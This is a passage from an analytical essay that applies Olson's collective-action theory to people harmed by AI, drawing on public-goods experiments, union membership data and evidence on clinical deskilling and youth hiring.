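With a return of 0.3 and ten players, a dollar in the account pays each player 30 cents, or $3 in all. The contributor loses 70 cents, and the group as a whole gains $2. A player who cares only about her own money contributes nothing as long as the return is below 1.

People contribute anyway. In most of the experiments that Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames published in 1981, players put roughly 40 to 60% of their money into the common account. Economics graduate students put in about 20%.

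In *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, Isaac and Walker (1988) tested the effects of group size and per-person return separately by comparing groups of four and ten at returns of 0.3 and 0.75. Larger groups did worse when the return to each person fell as the group grew. When the return stayed the same, they found no sign that size alone reduced contributions. At a return of 0.3, the groups of ten contributed significantly more than the groups of four.

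*Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) extended the comparison to groups of 40 and 100. Most of the games ran over several days, and the players earned extra course credit instead of cash. According to the summary in *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism*, the groups of 40 and 100 did better than the groups of four and ten at a return of 0.3, and size made no significant difference at 0.75. One result fits Olson's argument better. A group of 40 that played for cash at a return of only 0.03 was contributing about 5% by the fifth round and nothing by the tenth.

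That was a single group. Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2019) tested very low returns more thoroughly in *Public good provision by large groups*. They linked laboratories at four German universities so that up to 100 students could play at once for cash. The students received 120 euro cents in each of ten rounds, and eight groups played each version. The table shows the average share of this money that students contributed.

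| Players | Return | First round | Last round | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.25 | 41.8% | 12.6% | 26.9% |
| 60 | 0.02 | 26.3% | 2.8% | 11.1% |
| 60 | 0.04 | 35.6% | 7.5% | 20.2% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 32.1% | 3.7% | 13.4% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 39.1% | 7.7% | 22.8% |

At the same return, groups of 100 contributed slightly more than groups of 60. Doubling the return from 0.02 to 0.04 had a much bigger effect. Weimann and colleagues concluded that Olson was wrong to expect large groups with tiny returns to provide nothing, and the averages support them. The last round supports them less, because by then the large groups were contributing only between 3 and 8%. That was after ten rounds, and a real campaign may have to last for years.

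Their own explanation doesn't favor the workers either. They propose that people contribute when it is obvious that everyone gains if everyone contributes. They measure this by how far the return is above 1/N, the lowest return at which contributing benefits a group of N people. This fits their data well. For example, 100 players with a return of 0.02 contributed 13.4%, and 20 players with a return of 0.06 contributed 12.0%. Both returns are 0.01 above the minimum. But a worker in the $1 billion example gets back a millionth of each dollar she gives, 20,000 times less than the lowest return in the experiment, so her return is practically at the minimum. Their best-fitting equation still predicts average contributions of about 9% at the minimum, though none of their groups came that close to it.

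The games also leave out much of what makes organizing hard. The software collects the contributions for free, so the players face none of the organizing costs described in step one. Nobody spends money to defeat the group, as the five firms would. The experimenters also told the students exactly what each cent would do and tested them on it before play. A worker deciding whether to send $10, by contrast, doesn't know what her campaign will achieve, or even whether it is well run. On the other hand, the players were anonymous and couldn't talk, and other experiments have found that talking, especially face to face, increases cooperation. Weimann and colleagues therefore think these games represent large groups better than small ones.

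Evidence from outside the laboratory is less clear-cut. *Group Size and Collective Action*, a study of 21 villages in the Indian Himalayas that guard their own forests, found that medium-sized villages guarded them much better than small or large ones. The sample is small, but the finding fits neither Olson's claim nor its simple reverse.

### What Olson's defenders can still say

The case for nonrival goods depends on their being completely nonrival, or close to it. Suppose the members with $100 each, who never raised more than $100 between them, face mild crowding, so that each member's benefit is the total raised divided by the tenth root of the number of members. The benefit is $50 for a single member and about $72 for each of nine, but it falls to $63 with 99 members and $20 with ten million. Any crowding of this kind, however slight, eventually reduces each member's benefit because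 the total stops growing.

More importantly, the two sides are comparing different things. The critics compare groups whose members have equal stakes. Olson's political examples are mostly transfers, where a fixed sum moves from one side to the other, so more people on one side means less at stake for each. Decades earlier, in a passage that Esteban and Ray quote, the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto described a case in which a thousand people lose one franc each and one person gains a thousand. *Group size paradox* (Pecorino 2025) still puts this pattern at the center of Olson's idea. In such cases, headcount is a reasonably good guide to the stake per person.

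Harm from AI is often not a transfer of this kind. The graduate's lost career is worth as much to her whether a thousand or a million others lose theirs. Judging by group size alone would treat those others as an obstacle to organizing, but they may be able to help pay for it.

### What to measure instead of a headcount

For any group that AI harms, six measurements are more useful than its size:

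- What is one member's stake, and does it shrink as more people share the benefit? A rule that firms must train juniors protects every graduate, but a fixed number of reserved training posts is something they would have to split.
- Does the cost of the campaign rise with membership, or is it the same lobbying effort for a thousand people as for a million?
- How many members would have to pay for the payers to come out ahead, and could they afford it?
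- How unequal are the members? A group with a few rich or very committed people has a better chance than an equal group with the same average.
- Does success need a fixed number of people or a fixed share of the group, and do early contributions achieve anything by themselves?
- Do the likely contributors already know one another, and would they be giving money or time?

The hospital doctor does well on most of these, because her campaign is cheap and local and she sees her colleagues every day. The graduates have a much larger stake, but they have little money and no easy way to meet. None of the ten million workers has a stake worth fighting for individually, and the group has no obvious critical mass. They would be in the same position if there were only one million of them.

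## Step three: look for selective incentives

Olson argued that a large group would struggle to fund a lobby even if all its members wanted one. Yet the American Farm Bureau Federation, a farmers' lobby, had more than one and a half million members when he wrote. Olson explained that most of the farmers had joined for insurance and rebates on farm supplies, which normally went only to members, rather than for the lobbying.

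Selective incentives are benefits that an organization can withhold from people who don't contribute. A tariff raises the price for every grower, but an association's insurance company can refuse a grower who hasn't paid his dues. For a group that AI harms, this step means looking for such a benefit, finding out who controls it, and checking whether people could get it more cheaply elsewhere.

### The closed shop and the picket line

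Under a closed shop, an employer hires only union members. Under a union shop, the employer can hire anyone, but new employees must then join. Such rules are nearly as old as unions. The New York shoemakers' constitution of 1805 barred members from working for anyone who employed non-members. By the 1960s, arrangements that made it hard to stay out of the union covered roughly 95% of unionized American workers.

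Strikes also need a penalty for workers who don't join. Strikers lose their pay, while anyone who keeps working earns at least as much as before, so each worker has a financial reason to go in. A picket line makes going in unpleasant and sometimes dangerous. Olson thought this was the main reason early American strikes were so violent, especially when a union was first trying to organize a firm.

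Workers seemed to want compulsory membership. From 1947 to 1951, American law allowed a union shop only if a majority of all eligible employees approved it by secret ballot, and unions won 97% of these votes. Yet in the union branches that two researchers studied in the same era, often fewer than 5% of members came to meetings. In a long survey, members of one machinists' district complained more about poor attendance than about anything else, although they could have improved it by attending. Olson thought this behavior was consistent. Each member gained if the others attended but gained almost nothing by attending himself, and people similarly vote for taxes that they would never pay voluntarily.

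Compulsion can't explain how unions began, because a union has to exist before it can force anyone to join. Olson argued that small local unions formed without compulsion and imposed it later. Some unions also offered rewards. The Amalgamated Society of Engineers, founded in 1851 and the first large national union to last in Britain, paid its members unemployment, sickness and retirement benefits. American railroad unions sold accident insurance to men many commercial insurers refused. These benefits probably attracted fewer people once governments and private companies offered similar ones.

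### Lobbying as a by-product

Olson's by-product theory holds that large economic lobbies grow out of organizations that people join for some other reason. Suppose an association offers the ten million workers from step one legal insurance that is worth $60 a year to each buyer and costs $45 to provide. If it charges $55, each buyer is $5 better off and the association has $10 left for the campaign against the AI rule. A million buyers would fund the whole $10 million campaign, even if none of them had heard of the rule.

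But if a competitor sells the same insurance for $45, a worker saves $10 by switching, and the campaign loses its funding. Olson noted that an organization in a perfectly competitive market would have no surplus to spend on politics. To have one, it needs an advantage that rivals can't copy, such as a legal privilege or control over a profession.

The history of the Farm Bureau fits the theory well. From 1914, the federal government helped pay for county agents, who taught farmers better methods, and many states would fund an agent only where farmers had formed an association. Members of these associations, the first farm bureaus, had priority for the agent's time. In 1919 the bureaus formed a national federation, which had 466,000 members by 1921. Critics then objected to a publicly subsidized lobby, and a new agreement limited what the agents could do for the federation. Membership fell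 to 163,000 by 1933, although the federation was winning laws that farmers liked. Low farm prices may explain some of the fall, since they made dues harder to pay.

The Illinois bureau did much better. It set up supply cooperatives and insurance companies and kept most of the benefits for members. In 1925 it had a tenth fewer members than the one in neighboring Iowa, and by 1933 it had twice as many. This comparison is better evidence than the national trend, because farmers in both states had the same national lobby and faced broadly similar conditions. Other states copied Illinois, and national membership reached 1,275,000 in 1947.

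Doctors had different reasons to join the American Medical Association and its local societies. A member facing a malpractice suit could expect colleagues to testify for him, while a non-member paid more for insurance and might not get a hospital post. The association also published the journal that doctors read. In a Michigan survey, 89% of doctors received it, and fewer than 30% read any medical literature besides that and their state society's journal. Many state legislatures made membership of the state bar association compulsory for lawyers. In his later dictionary entry, Olson added certification and referrals to the benefits a professional body can offer. University professors got their journals and conferences from independent learned societies, so their political association had little to offer them and never became as powerful as the doctors' association.

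Newer evidence suggests that people join unions for protection. *Why Unions Survive* (Murphy, 2020) treats union membership among British teachers as a form of legal insurance and examines how membership changed after news stories about allegations against teachers. Every five stories in a region raised membership there by 2.2 percentage points the following year, and the effect was larger among teachers who resembled the person in the news. Murphy estimates that this can explain 45% of the growth in teacher union membership between 1992 and 2010.

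One drawback of selective incentives is that people who join an association for its insurance have little control over its politics. Olson observed that the Farm Bureau seemed to grow fastest when polls and elections suggested that its policies were least popular with farmers. People harmed by AI could therefore belong to a rich and well-connected association that does nothing about the harm.

### Why small branches help

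Approval and disapproval are also selective incentives, since colleagues can be warm to those who help and cold to those who don't. Olson thought they worked only among people who know one another and can see that one person's shirking makes a difference. The farmer who grows the most, for example, usually has the highest standing in his community, even though he does the most to lower the price for the others.

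A large group can still use social pressure if it is a federation of small ones. The national body gives the branches benefits such as expert staff and a strike fund, and the branches pressure their members. Olson thought American unions were losing this advantage by the 1960s because many locals had grown to more than a thousand members.

Nordic evidence supports him on the value of personal contact. *Changes in union density in the Nordic countries* (Kjellberg, 2025) describes a 2019 Norwegian survey in which 40% of union members said that a colleague or union representative at work had recruited them, and only 25% had joined on their own initiative. It also cites research finding that a union presence in the workplace almost doubles an employee's probability of being a member. Part of that difference must arise because unions set up branches where they already have members.

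### What happened when American unions lost compulsory fees

Until 2018, public-sector unions in many American states could charge a fee to employees who declined to join. DiSalvo, writing for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, points out that this gave most workers a strong reason to join, because they had to pay the union either way. Joining cost them only the difference between the fee and full dues. After the Supreme Court ended the fees in Janus v. AFSCME, an employee could pay nothing and still get the wages and conditions the union negotiated.

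Olson wrote that if workers followed the same profit motive as businessmen, enforcing a ban on compulsory membership "would bring about the death of trade unions". Bagchi (2026) tested something close to this in *The Impact of the United States Supreme Court’s Ruling in Janus*, using membership records from 17 state and 376 local governments. The table shows the fall in dues-paying members since June 2018, with larger workforces given more weight.

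| Year | All governments | Local governments | State governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9.4% | 6.0% | 14.0% |
| 2020 | 10.9% | 7.7% | 15.2% |
| 2021 | 15.0% | 10.1% | 21.6% |

Some of the fall reflects a smaller workforce, and adjusting for this reduces the three-year figure from 15.0% to 13.5%. Teachers, police officers and firefighters left at lower rates, which Bagchi attributes to their stronger attachment to their unions.

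Other observers saw less damage. Bloomberg Law's *Unions Fend Off Membership Exodus in 2 Years Since Janus Ruling* (2020) found that unions had largely avoided mass departures. The American Bar Association's *Impact of Janus on the Labor Movement*, which is sympathetic to unions, reports that organized campaigns to get members to quit had no significant effect. Lizzeri's Princeton undergraduate thesis, *Janus-Faced Consequences of Ending Agency Fees* (2026), used a national survey to compare the affected states with states that had banned compulsory fees before 2002. It found that free riding hardly changed for five years and then rose by about three percentage points.

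The delay would make sense if most existing members stayed out of habit while new employees never joined. But even on Bagchi's figures, about 85% of the members were still paying after three years, though they could have kept the money. Selective incentives clearly matter, since the unions quickly lost many members when one was removed. Olson's stronger claim, that a large union can't survive without compulsion or substantial private benefits, looks doubtful. His defenders can reply that members still get help with grievances and the good opinion of their colleagues, and that three years is not long.

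The effect on wages is unclear. Bagchi found none, while Lizzeri found that pay fell by about 3%. Most of that fall came in the first year, before unions had lost much, so Lizzeri suggests that employers were anticipating weaker unions. *After Janus*, an article in the *California Law Review*, argues that free riding on existing benefits is a lesser problem than having no benefits at all, because unions won't negotiate effectively if they can't make everyone who benefits share the cost.

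### Unions that run unemployment insurance

In Denmark, Finland and Sweden, unions run state-subsidized unemployment insurance funds, an arrangement called the Ghent system. Union membership is high in all three countries. In 2023, 68% of employees in Denmark and Sweden belonged to a union, compared with 22% in Britain and 10% in the United States. Finland's share was 55% in 2021.

Kjellberg points out that the insurance is not strictly a selective incentive, because an employee can join the fund without joining the union. About one in four members of the Swedish union funds has done so. Many people still treat the two as a package. When researchers asked Swedish union members why they had joined, access to the unemployment fund came third out of 18 reasons. Help in a dispute with the employer came first, and extra income insurance, which is only for union members, came second.

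Norway has similar labor institutions but no Ghent system, so it makes a fairly good comparison with Sweden.

| Union density | Norway, 2022 | Sweden, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Public sector | 79% | 78% |
| Private sector | 38% | 64% |
| Retail and wholesale trade | 26% | 59% |
| Hotels and restaurants | 16% | 38% |

The insurance seems to matter most where jobs are insecure and unions struggle to keep branches going. It can't be essential everywhere, since Norwegian public employees join just as often without it. Iceland doesn't have a Ghent system either, and its union density is the highest, at 92%. But employees there have to pay union dues even if they don't join, much like American public employees before Janus.

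A change in Swedish policy offers a clearer test. *The Swedish Ghent system and trade unions under pressure* (Kjellberg, 2009) describes how a new center-right government sharply raised the fees for union unemployment funds in January 2007. Unions lost 8% of their members in two years, and density fell from 77% to 71%. Kjellberg's *The Decline in Swedish Union Density since 2007* puts the loss at 245,000 people and says the last comparable fall followed the unions' defeat in the general strike of 1909. The higher fees seem a likelier cause than a sudden loss of interest in collective bargaining.

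The insurance doesn't explain everything. Kjellberg and Nergaard (2022), in *Union Density in Norway and Sweden*, note that density among blue-collar workers also fell in Norway, where nobody had changed a Ghent system. In Sweden, blue-collar density fell from 70% in 2009 to 58% in 2023, while white-collar density hardly changed. The difference is partly because the extra income insurance covers only earnings above a ceiling that low-paid workers seldom reach, so white-collar unions had a more valuable benefit to offer.

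Finland shows how a competitor like the $45 insurer in the invented example can weaken unions. Eurofound's *Independent unemployment insurance fund undermining unions* describes YTK, a fund with no union attached, which grew rapidly in the 1990s while union density fell. By 2000, it had signed up 8% of men and 6% of women in the labor force. But its growth may have been partly a result of people's declining interest in unions.

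From 2008, the Swedish government also tied each fund's fee more closely to unemployment among its members. Under a similar rule, workers in the occupations AI hit hardest would pay the most to stay insured, and their unions would probably lose members when they most needed them.

### People who join on principle

Many people support organizations that give them no material benefit. In 1961, Peter Clark and James Q. Wilson distinguished three kinds of reward: material ones such as money, solidary ones such as friendship and status, and purposive ones, which come from serving a cause. OpenStax's *Collective Action and Interest Group Formation* gives an American example of each. AARP, which represents older people, offers hotel and insurance discounts that can be worth more than its dues. People may join the NAACP, a civil rights organization, partly to be with others who have faced the same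 inequality. Some members of the American Civil Liberties Union detest some of the people it defends but stay because they believe in the principle it is defending.

Solidary rewards such as friendship fit Olson's theory easily, because a group can withhold them from people who don't help. Purposive rewards are harder to fit. Olson argued in a footnote that guilt is also a selective incentive if only those who don't contribute feel it. But he refused to use this to explain any actual group, because nobody can verify another person's motives and a theory that counts every motive as an incentive can't be proved wrong.

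He was right to refuse, but refusing leaves a gap in the theory. Olson admitted that his theory was insufficient for philanthropic and religious lobbies. The civil rights, antiwar, environmental and women's movements have since kept up large-scale activity for years, and private benefits don't seem to explain much of it. For *The Organization of Interests* (1980), the political scientist Terry Moe surveyed members of business and farm groups in Minnesota. Many of them counted politics among their reasons for belonging and thought their own contribution made a difference, contrary to Olson's assumption that members know it doesn't.

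Olson's defenders have two reasonable answers. First, the Swedish survey suggests that private benefits dominate, at least for unions. Three of the top four reasons for membership concerned the risk of losing one's job. Second, groups that depend on conviction tend to recruit a tiny share of the people they speak for. Olson quoted a count from around 1960 that put the National Consumers' League's membership at about one American consumer in 160,000, while the Illinois Farm Bureau had nearly every farmer in the state.

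Even a small share of the group may be enough, since a few committed members can sometimes pay for a whole campaign (step two). Conviction could therefore plausibly fund a lobby, but it is a poor basis for any plan that needs most of the group to take part.

### Why the unemployed rarely organize

Olson gave two reasons for his claim that the unemployed are "nowhere organized for collective action". They have no jobs that could be made conditional on membership, and no shared workplace where they could set up a picket line. People trying to enter a closed profession have the same problem. Olson concluded that selective incentives mostly favor people who are already well placed. Doctors and lawyers usually organized before manual workers did, and skilled workers before unskilled ones.

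Taken literally, "nowhere" is historically wrong. In 1930, the American Communist Party began setting up unemployed councils in the big cities. Crowds blocked evictions, carried furniture back into apartments, and occupied relief offices until officials agreed to help particular families. Socialists and others built rival groups, and by 1936 most of these had merged into a national body, the Workers Alliance, which faded within a few years.

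The councils fit Olson's theory better than they fit his remark. They offered private benefits, since a family that turned out for its neighbors could presumably expect the same in return. The relief office also served as a substitute for the workplace, since the unemployed had to go there anyway.

In *Poor People's Movements* (1977), Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward argued instead that the poor win concessions by disruption, and that leaders waste the opportunity when they turn to building formal organizations with dues and lobbyists. On their account, officials expanded relief because they feared disorder, and the Workers Alliance had less influence than the unruly local groups before it. They agree with Olson that the poor seldom build lasting mass organizations, but they don't think the poor need them.

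The argument is partly convincing. It shows that a group without members or funds can still get something, which Olson overlooks by focusing on organizations. But relief also expanded after unemployment had reached about a quarter of the workforce and voters had replaced the government, so it is hard to say how much the disorder achieved. Disruption is also subject to free riding, because someone who stays home avoids the risk of arrest and may get the relief anyway. And it doesn't provide the steady pressure that correction by small steps requires, since somebody has to notice when officials quietly cut the benefit again.

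### Applying the test to people harmed by AI

Workers whom AI displaces have their best chance to organize before they lose their jobs. While they are employed, a union can help with grievances, protect them in a layoff, and strike over AI (step six). News of AI layoffs should make that protection more attractive if it has the same effect as news of allegations against British teachers. Most of these incentives disappear after dismissal. A Ghent fund gives people a reason to keep up their membership, but the United States has no such system, and people who claim benefits online don't meet in a relief office. A settlement that pays only those who file a claim can also be an incentive, though usually for a single case (step five).

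The accounting graduate who never gets a first job is in a worse position, because she has no employer to bargain with and no job to protect. The most promising route is to recruit people like her while they are still students. In the Norwegian survey, 30% of union members had joined through student membership. An accountants' association could also recruit students, and it may control a qualification that she wants. But its established members may include the partners who stopped hiring juniors, so it could collect her dues without addressing her problem.

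Professionals who are losing skill are the best placed of the four groups. The hospital doctor probably already belongs to an association with journals, conferences and some influence over training. The association can also offer her advice or insurance if she worries about legal blame for an error made with an AI tool. But it may prefer to spend its surplus on doctors' pay, and AI tools that answer technical questions could make its publications less valuable.

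For citizens who are losing political voice, almost no private benefit is available, because any protection of their influence would reach everyone. AARP sells discounts to one large part of the public, but that part is an age group with common needs. Voting is easier to get from citizens than membership. Olson thought it often takes so little effort that people disregard the effort, and he quoted Samuel Johnson's remark that the English of his day would not give twenty shillings to restore the exiled Stuart kings, but would favor it by twenty to one if a mere vote were enough. Citizens may therefore vote on AI in large numbers without joining anything, as long as somebody else puts the question to them.

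### How long organizing takes

Even groups that can find a selective incentive usually need a long time to make it work. In his dictionary entry, Olson wrote that success generally takes ingenious leadership and favorable circumstances, and he expected many such organizations only in societies that had long been stable. The New York shoemakers had their closed-shop rule in 1805, but the big American mass-production industries did not unionize until after 1935. The Farm Bureau took about four decades to go from the first federal money for county agents to a stable membership of a million and a half.

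AI is moving much faster than that. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and AI companies now release new models every few months. In 1923, four years after its founding, the Farm Bureau was losing members and had not yet found the business model that saved it. An occupation that AI transforms within a decade may no longer exist in its old form by the time its members find an incentive that keeps them organized.

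The comparison is a little unfair, because membership can grow very quickly once an organization and a favorable law are in place. American union membership rose from 447,000 in 1897 to more than two million in 1904. It rose by 55% in 1937, the year the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring employers to bargain with any union that a majority of their workers chose. But unions already existed in both periods and could recruit as soon as conditions improved. A medical association could start pressing for unaided reading time this year, but the accounting graduates would first need an organization to join.

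## Step four: ask whether the people harmed know it and see a common cause

The accounting graduate will look for an organization to join only if she believes that she and other people lost jobs to AI. Olson's model assumes this kind of knowledge. But people harmed by AI may never face the choice of whether to free ride, because they may not know there is anything to contribute to.

Before people can campaign together over a loss to AI, they have to notice the loss, trace it to AI, and see that others are in the same position. Even then, those who gain more from AI as users than they lose may not want to campaign against it.

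### Why it can make sense not to know

In 1957, the economist Anthony Downs argued that voters often have good reason to stay uninformed about politics. Economists call this rational ignorance, which means not learning something because finding out would take more effort than the knowledge is worth.

Suppose one of the ten million workers from step one has a free hour. If she spends it comparing car insurance, she may save $100, because she can switch insurers by herself. The AI rule will also cost her $100, but reading about it for an hour saves her nothing unless what she does next changes the result. Each of the five firms has $200 million at stake in the same rule, so it will pay a lawyer to read every draft. Search engines and chatbots make it easier to learn about the rule, but only for someone who already suspects it exists.

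People have much more reason to learn about their own prospects than about policy. The graduate will want to know whether accounting firms are still hiring juniors, since she can train for something else if they aren't. She has little reason to find out which committee is considering a rule on junior training. If she retrains, the group that might have campaigned for the rule loses a member.

### The sugar quota

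The textbook case of rational ignorance is the American sugar quota, which limits cheap imports and keeps the domestic price high. Macmillan's *Special Interests and the Incentive to Be Informed* puts the cost at $5 or $6 a year per person and notes that few consumers know the quota exists. GAO's *Sugar Program* (2023), a report by Congress's auditors, puts the cost of the whole sugar program to consumers higher, at $2.5 billion to $3.5 billion a year, or roughly $7 to $10 per American. Producers gain $1.4 billion to $2.7 billion, and the economy loses about $1 billion on balance.

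In a 2003 article, the political scientist Susanne Lohmann used the sugar quota to argue that free riding is not enough to explain why minorities win. The figures usually quoted from the article are that the quota created 2,261 jobs and reduced overall welfare by $1.162 billion, or more than $500,000 per job. Free riding explains why shoppers don't pay for a lobby against the quota, but not why they lose when they can vote and far outnumber sugar growers. Lohmann's explanation is unequal information. In her account, people judge politicians more by how well they serve the interests that matter most to them personally than by the general welfare.

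In a hypothetical district of 1,000 growers and 99,000 shoppers, the representative votes for the quota. If 90% of the growers notice and reward her, she gains 900 votes, even if the growers have no organization. She comes out ahead as long as fewer than 900 shoppers, about 0.9% of them, notice and punish her.

Unequal information and free riding are compatible explanations, though. *An Information Rationale for the Power of Special Interests* (Lohmann 1998) combined them in an earlier model. In it, politicians favor the groups that watch them most closely. These tend to be small groups, because watching takes effort and members of large groups leave it to each other. So the shoppers lose because they know less, and they stay uninformed partly because they free ride. Lohmann also found that the overall effect on voters was ambiguous, because scrutiny by a few attentive groups still helps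 to remove bad politicians.

A group whose members know their shared interest but free ride needs dues or selective incentives. If the members don't know their interest, simply telling them may get the group quite far, since voting on the news takes very little effort.

The job figures are shaky. Triantis (2012), in *Commentary on 2006 U.S. Department of Commerce report*, traces them to a 1994 book that used 1990 data and counted only production jobs. Other official estimates imply that ending the program would eliminate more than 18,500 jobs in growing and processing sugar. Triantis also gives the book's net cost per job as $256,966, half of what Lohmann's totals imply. He wrote for the American Sugar Alliance, an industry group with a stake in the dispute. But the cost to each shopper is small whichever job count is right. The commentary also illustrates unequal attention, because the industry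 was still commissioning a detailed rebuttal of a government report six years after it came out, which shoppers would be unlikely to do.

### A doctor may not notice that she is losing skill

Colonoscopy provides some of the best evidence on lost skill because the specialty already tracks doctors' adenoma detection rates. A doctor's rate is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

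Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centers that had begun using AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. The 19 doctors in the study had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the detection rate fell from 28.4% in the three months before the tool was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after. Zhou (2025) summarizes and criticizes the study in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

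Zhou's main worry is that the patients in the two periods differed in ways the statistics could not fully correct. The study also didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, so they may have been hurrying. The average number of adenomas found per examination fell too, but not by a statistically significant amount, and the number of advanced ones hardly changed. One difference between the patients strengthens the finding. The later period had more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so the detection rate should have risen slightly.

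A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The table shows the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
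|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after the removal differed significantly from its starting rate. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that this may differ from the Polish result because the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, while the Norwegians had stopped. The loss may therefore be real but temporary, though it could persist for a doctor whose hospital never turns the tool off. The trial is also less conclusive than it looks, because its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

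A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, followed doctors at a single center for three years and found no decline in their unaided work. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on the study, calls this reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the AI system. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, reviewed the wider medical evidence and concluded, it seems rightly, that it does not establish how large or lasting such losses of skill are.

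Even if the Polish result is correct, the doctors could easily have missed it. If a doctor whose skill hasn't changed compares her last 100 unaided examinations with the 100 before, chance alone will produce a drop of six percentage points or more about one time in five. To have a good chance of detecting a real fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, she would need about 800 examinations from each period.

*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, takes a more hopeful view. It argues that a lost skill is easier to detect than other harms to learning, because scores fall on tests that the person used to pass. This is true where somebody tests people without the tool and pools the results, but a hospital that leaves the tool on has no such scores. People's own impressions may not help much. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes controlled experiments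 in which ChatGPT raised people's scores on logical reasoning, but they overestimated how well they had done.

### A job never offered has no identifiable victim

A graduate without a job knows that she doesn't have one. Her difficulty is finding out why.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, examined payroll records for millions of American workers through June 2026. They found no evidence of widespread job losses. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

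Part of this gap is growth that never happened. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports that since November 2022, employment of this age group has fallen by 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grown by 10% in the rest. In a national household survey, according to *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), young people in exposed jobs had lost ground relative to others, but their number had hardly changed.

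Evidence from other countries is mixed. SIEPR, a Stanford economic policy institute, says other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) reports that Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

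The French finding is compatible with the American one, since a firm can employ fewer juniors without dismissing anyone. The Canadian finding is a more serious challenge, because it suggests that something other than AI, such as a weak economy, is keeping young people out of work. Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026) that the American pattern remains when he excludes the tech industry, which makes a slump in that industry an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule out every other cause. A graduate who looks into the question will find that the experts disagree.

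Even if they all agreed, she couldn't tell whether AI was the reason she didn't get a job. Suppose 400 graduates apply for what would have been 100 junior posts, and AI reduces the number of posts to 81. The firms turn away 319 people, but they would have turned away 300 of them anyway. The other 19, about 6% of those rejected, missed out because of AI, and nobody can tell which 19 they are. If a firm had dismissed 19 accountants instead, they would know when it happened, which employer to blame and how to contact one another.

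This also changes what each person has at stake. In step one, the graduate had definitely lost a career worth $500,000 to her. In this example, each applicant's chance of a post has fallen from 25% to about 20%, a loss worth about $24,000 on average. That is still a large stake, and each of the 400 applicants has it, including those who got jobs. But people don't usually experience a five-point fall in their chances as an injury.

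A rejected applicant can also see other explanations much more clearly than she can see AI's role. *The Capability Transfer* cites data from the jobs site Indeed showing that people with at least ten years' experience sent 30% of applications for entry-level jobs in May 2026. If one of them gets the job, she will probably think she was rejected because he had more experience. Other graduates may explain their own rejections the same way, and then they won't see that they have anything in common beyond bad luck.

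### Nobody seems to have measured a loss of voice

No one appears to have directly measured whether people are losing political voice to AI. To test Kulveit and colleagues' projection, researchers would have to check whether officials respond less to citizens as governments come to rely on taxes on AI profits instead of wages. No government relies mainly on such taxes yet.

The nearest evidence is a survey of how people feel. In *What is Work For*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Workers who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry were more pessimistic about politics and more inclined to see the political system as "rigged", especially if they valued their work for more than the money. But this measures trust, which can be lower or higher than the government's actual responsiveness justifies.

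If the loss comes, it will probably be very hard to notice. One vote almost never decides an election, and officials have always ignored many letters. The bus driver who gets no reply can't tell whether his letter would have mattered more ten years ago. To find out, he would need to compare thousands of letters and decisions over many years, and he has no reason to do that by himself.

### People may blame something else

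Older research on automation suggests that people who lose work to machines often direct their anger elsewhere. American workers at higher risk of automation are more likely to oppose free trade and immigration. Telling people about automation may not change this. In three studies described in Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019), the political scientist Baobao Zhang gave people evidence that automation was a bigger threat to jobs than immigration or trade. Their views on immigration and trade stayed the same.

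A decade of national surveys shows that Americans like technology even though they worry about losing jobs to it. In *Restrict foreigners, not robots*, Wu (2023) argues from a survey experiment that people therefore try to protect workers by supporting restrictions on foreigners rather than on technology. If this is right, a person can understand that a machine threatens her job and still campaign about something else.

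These findings may be out of date, because Zhang's studies came before ChatGPT and AI is now in the news every day. People could even make the opposite mistake and blame AI for losses it didn't cause. The young Canadians who can't find work in jobs with little exposure to AI might do this. That would make the group larger and easier to organize, since people act on what they believe. But a campaign that blamed AI mistakenly would probably win the wrong policy. Slowing AI down wouldn't help someone who was out of work because of a recession.

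### Losing as a worker and gaining as a user

Many people who lose something to AI also use it and benefit from it, whereas Olson's growers, at least as growers, only gain from the tariff.

Doctors are the clearest case. In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors found more polyps while the AI was on. In a Swedish breast screening trial that Sánchez describes, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and reduced the work of reading scans by 44%. A doctor who is slowly losing her unaided skill may therefore have a lighter workload and healthier patients. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which calls deskilling a "contested first signal", notes that a person and an AI system together are often more capable than before, even if the person may be less capable alone.

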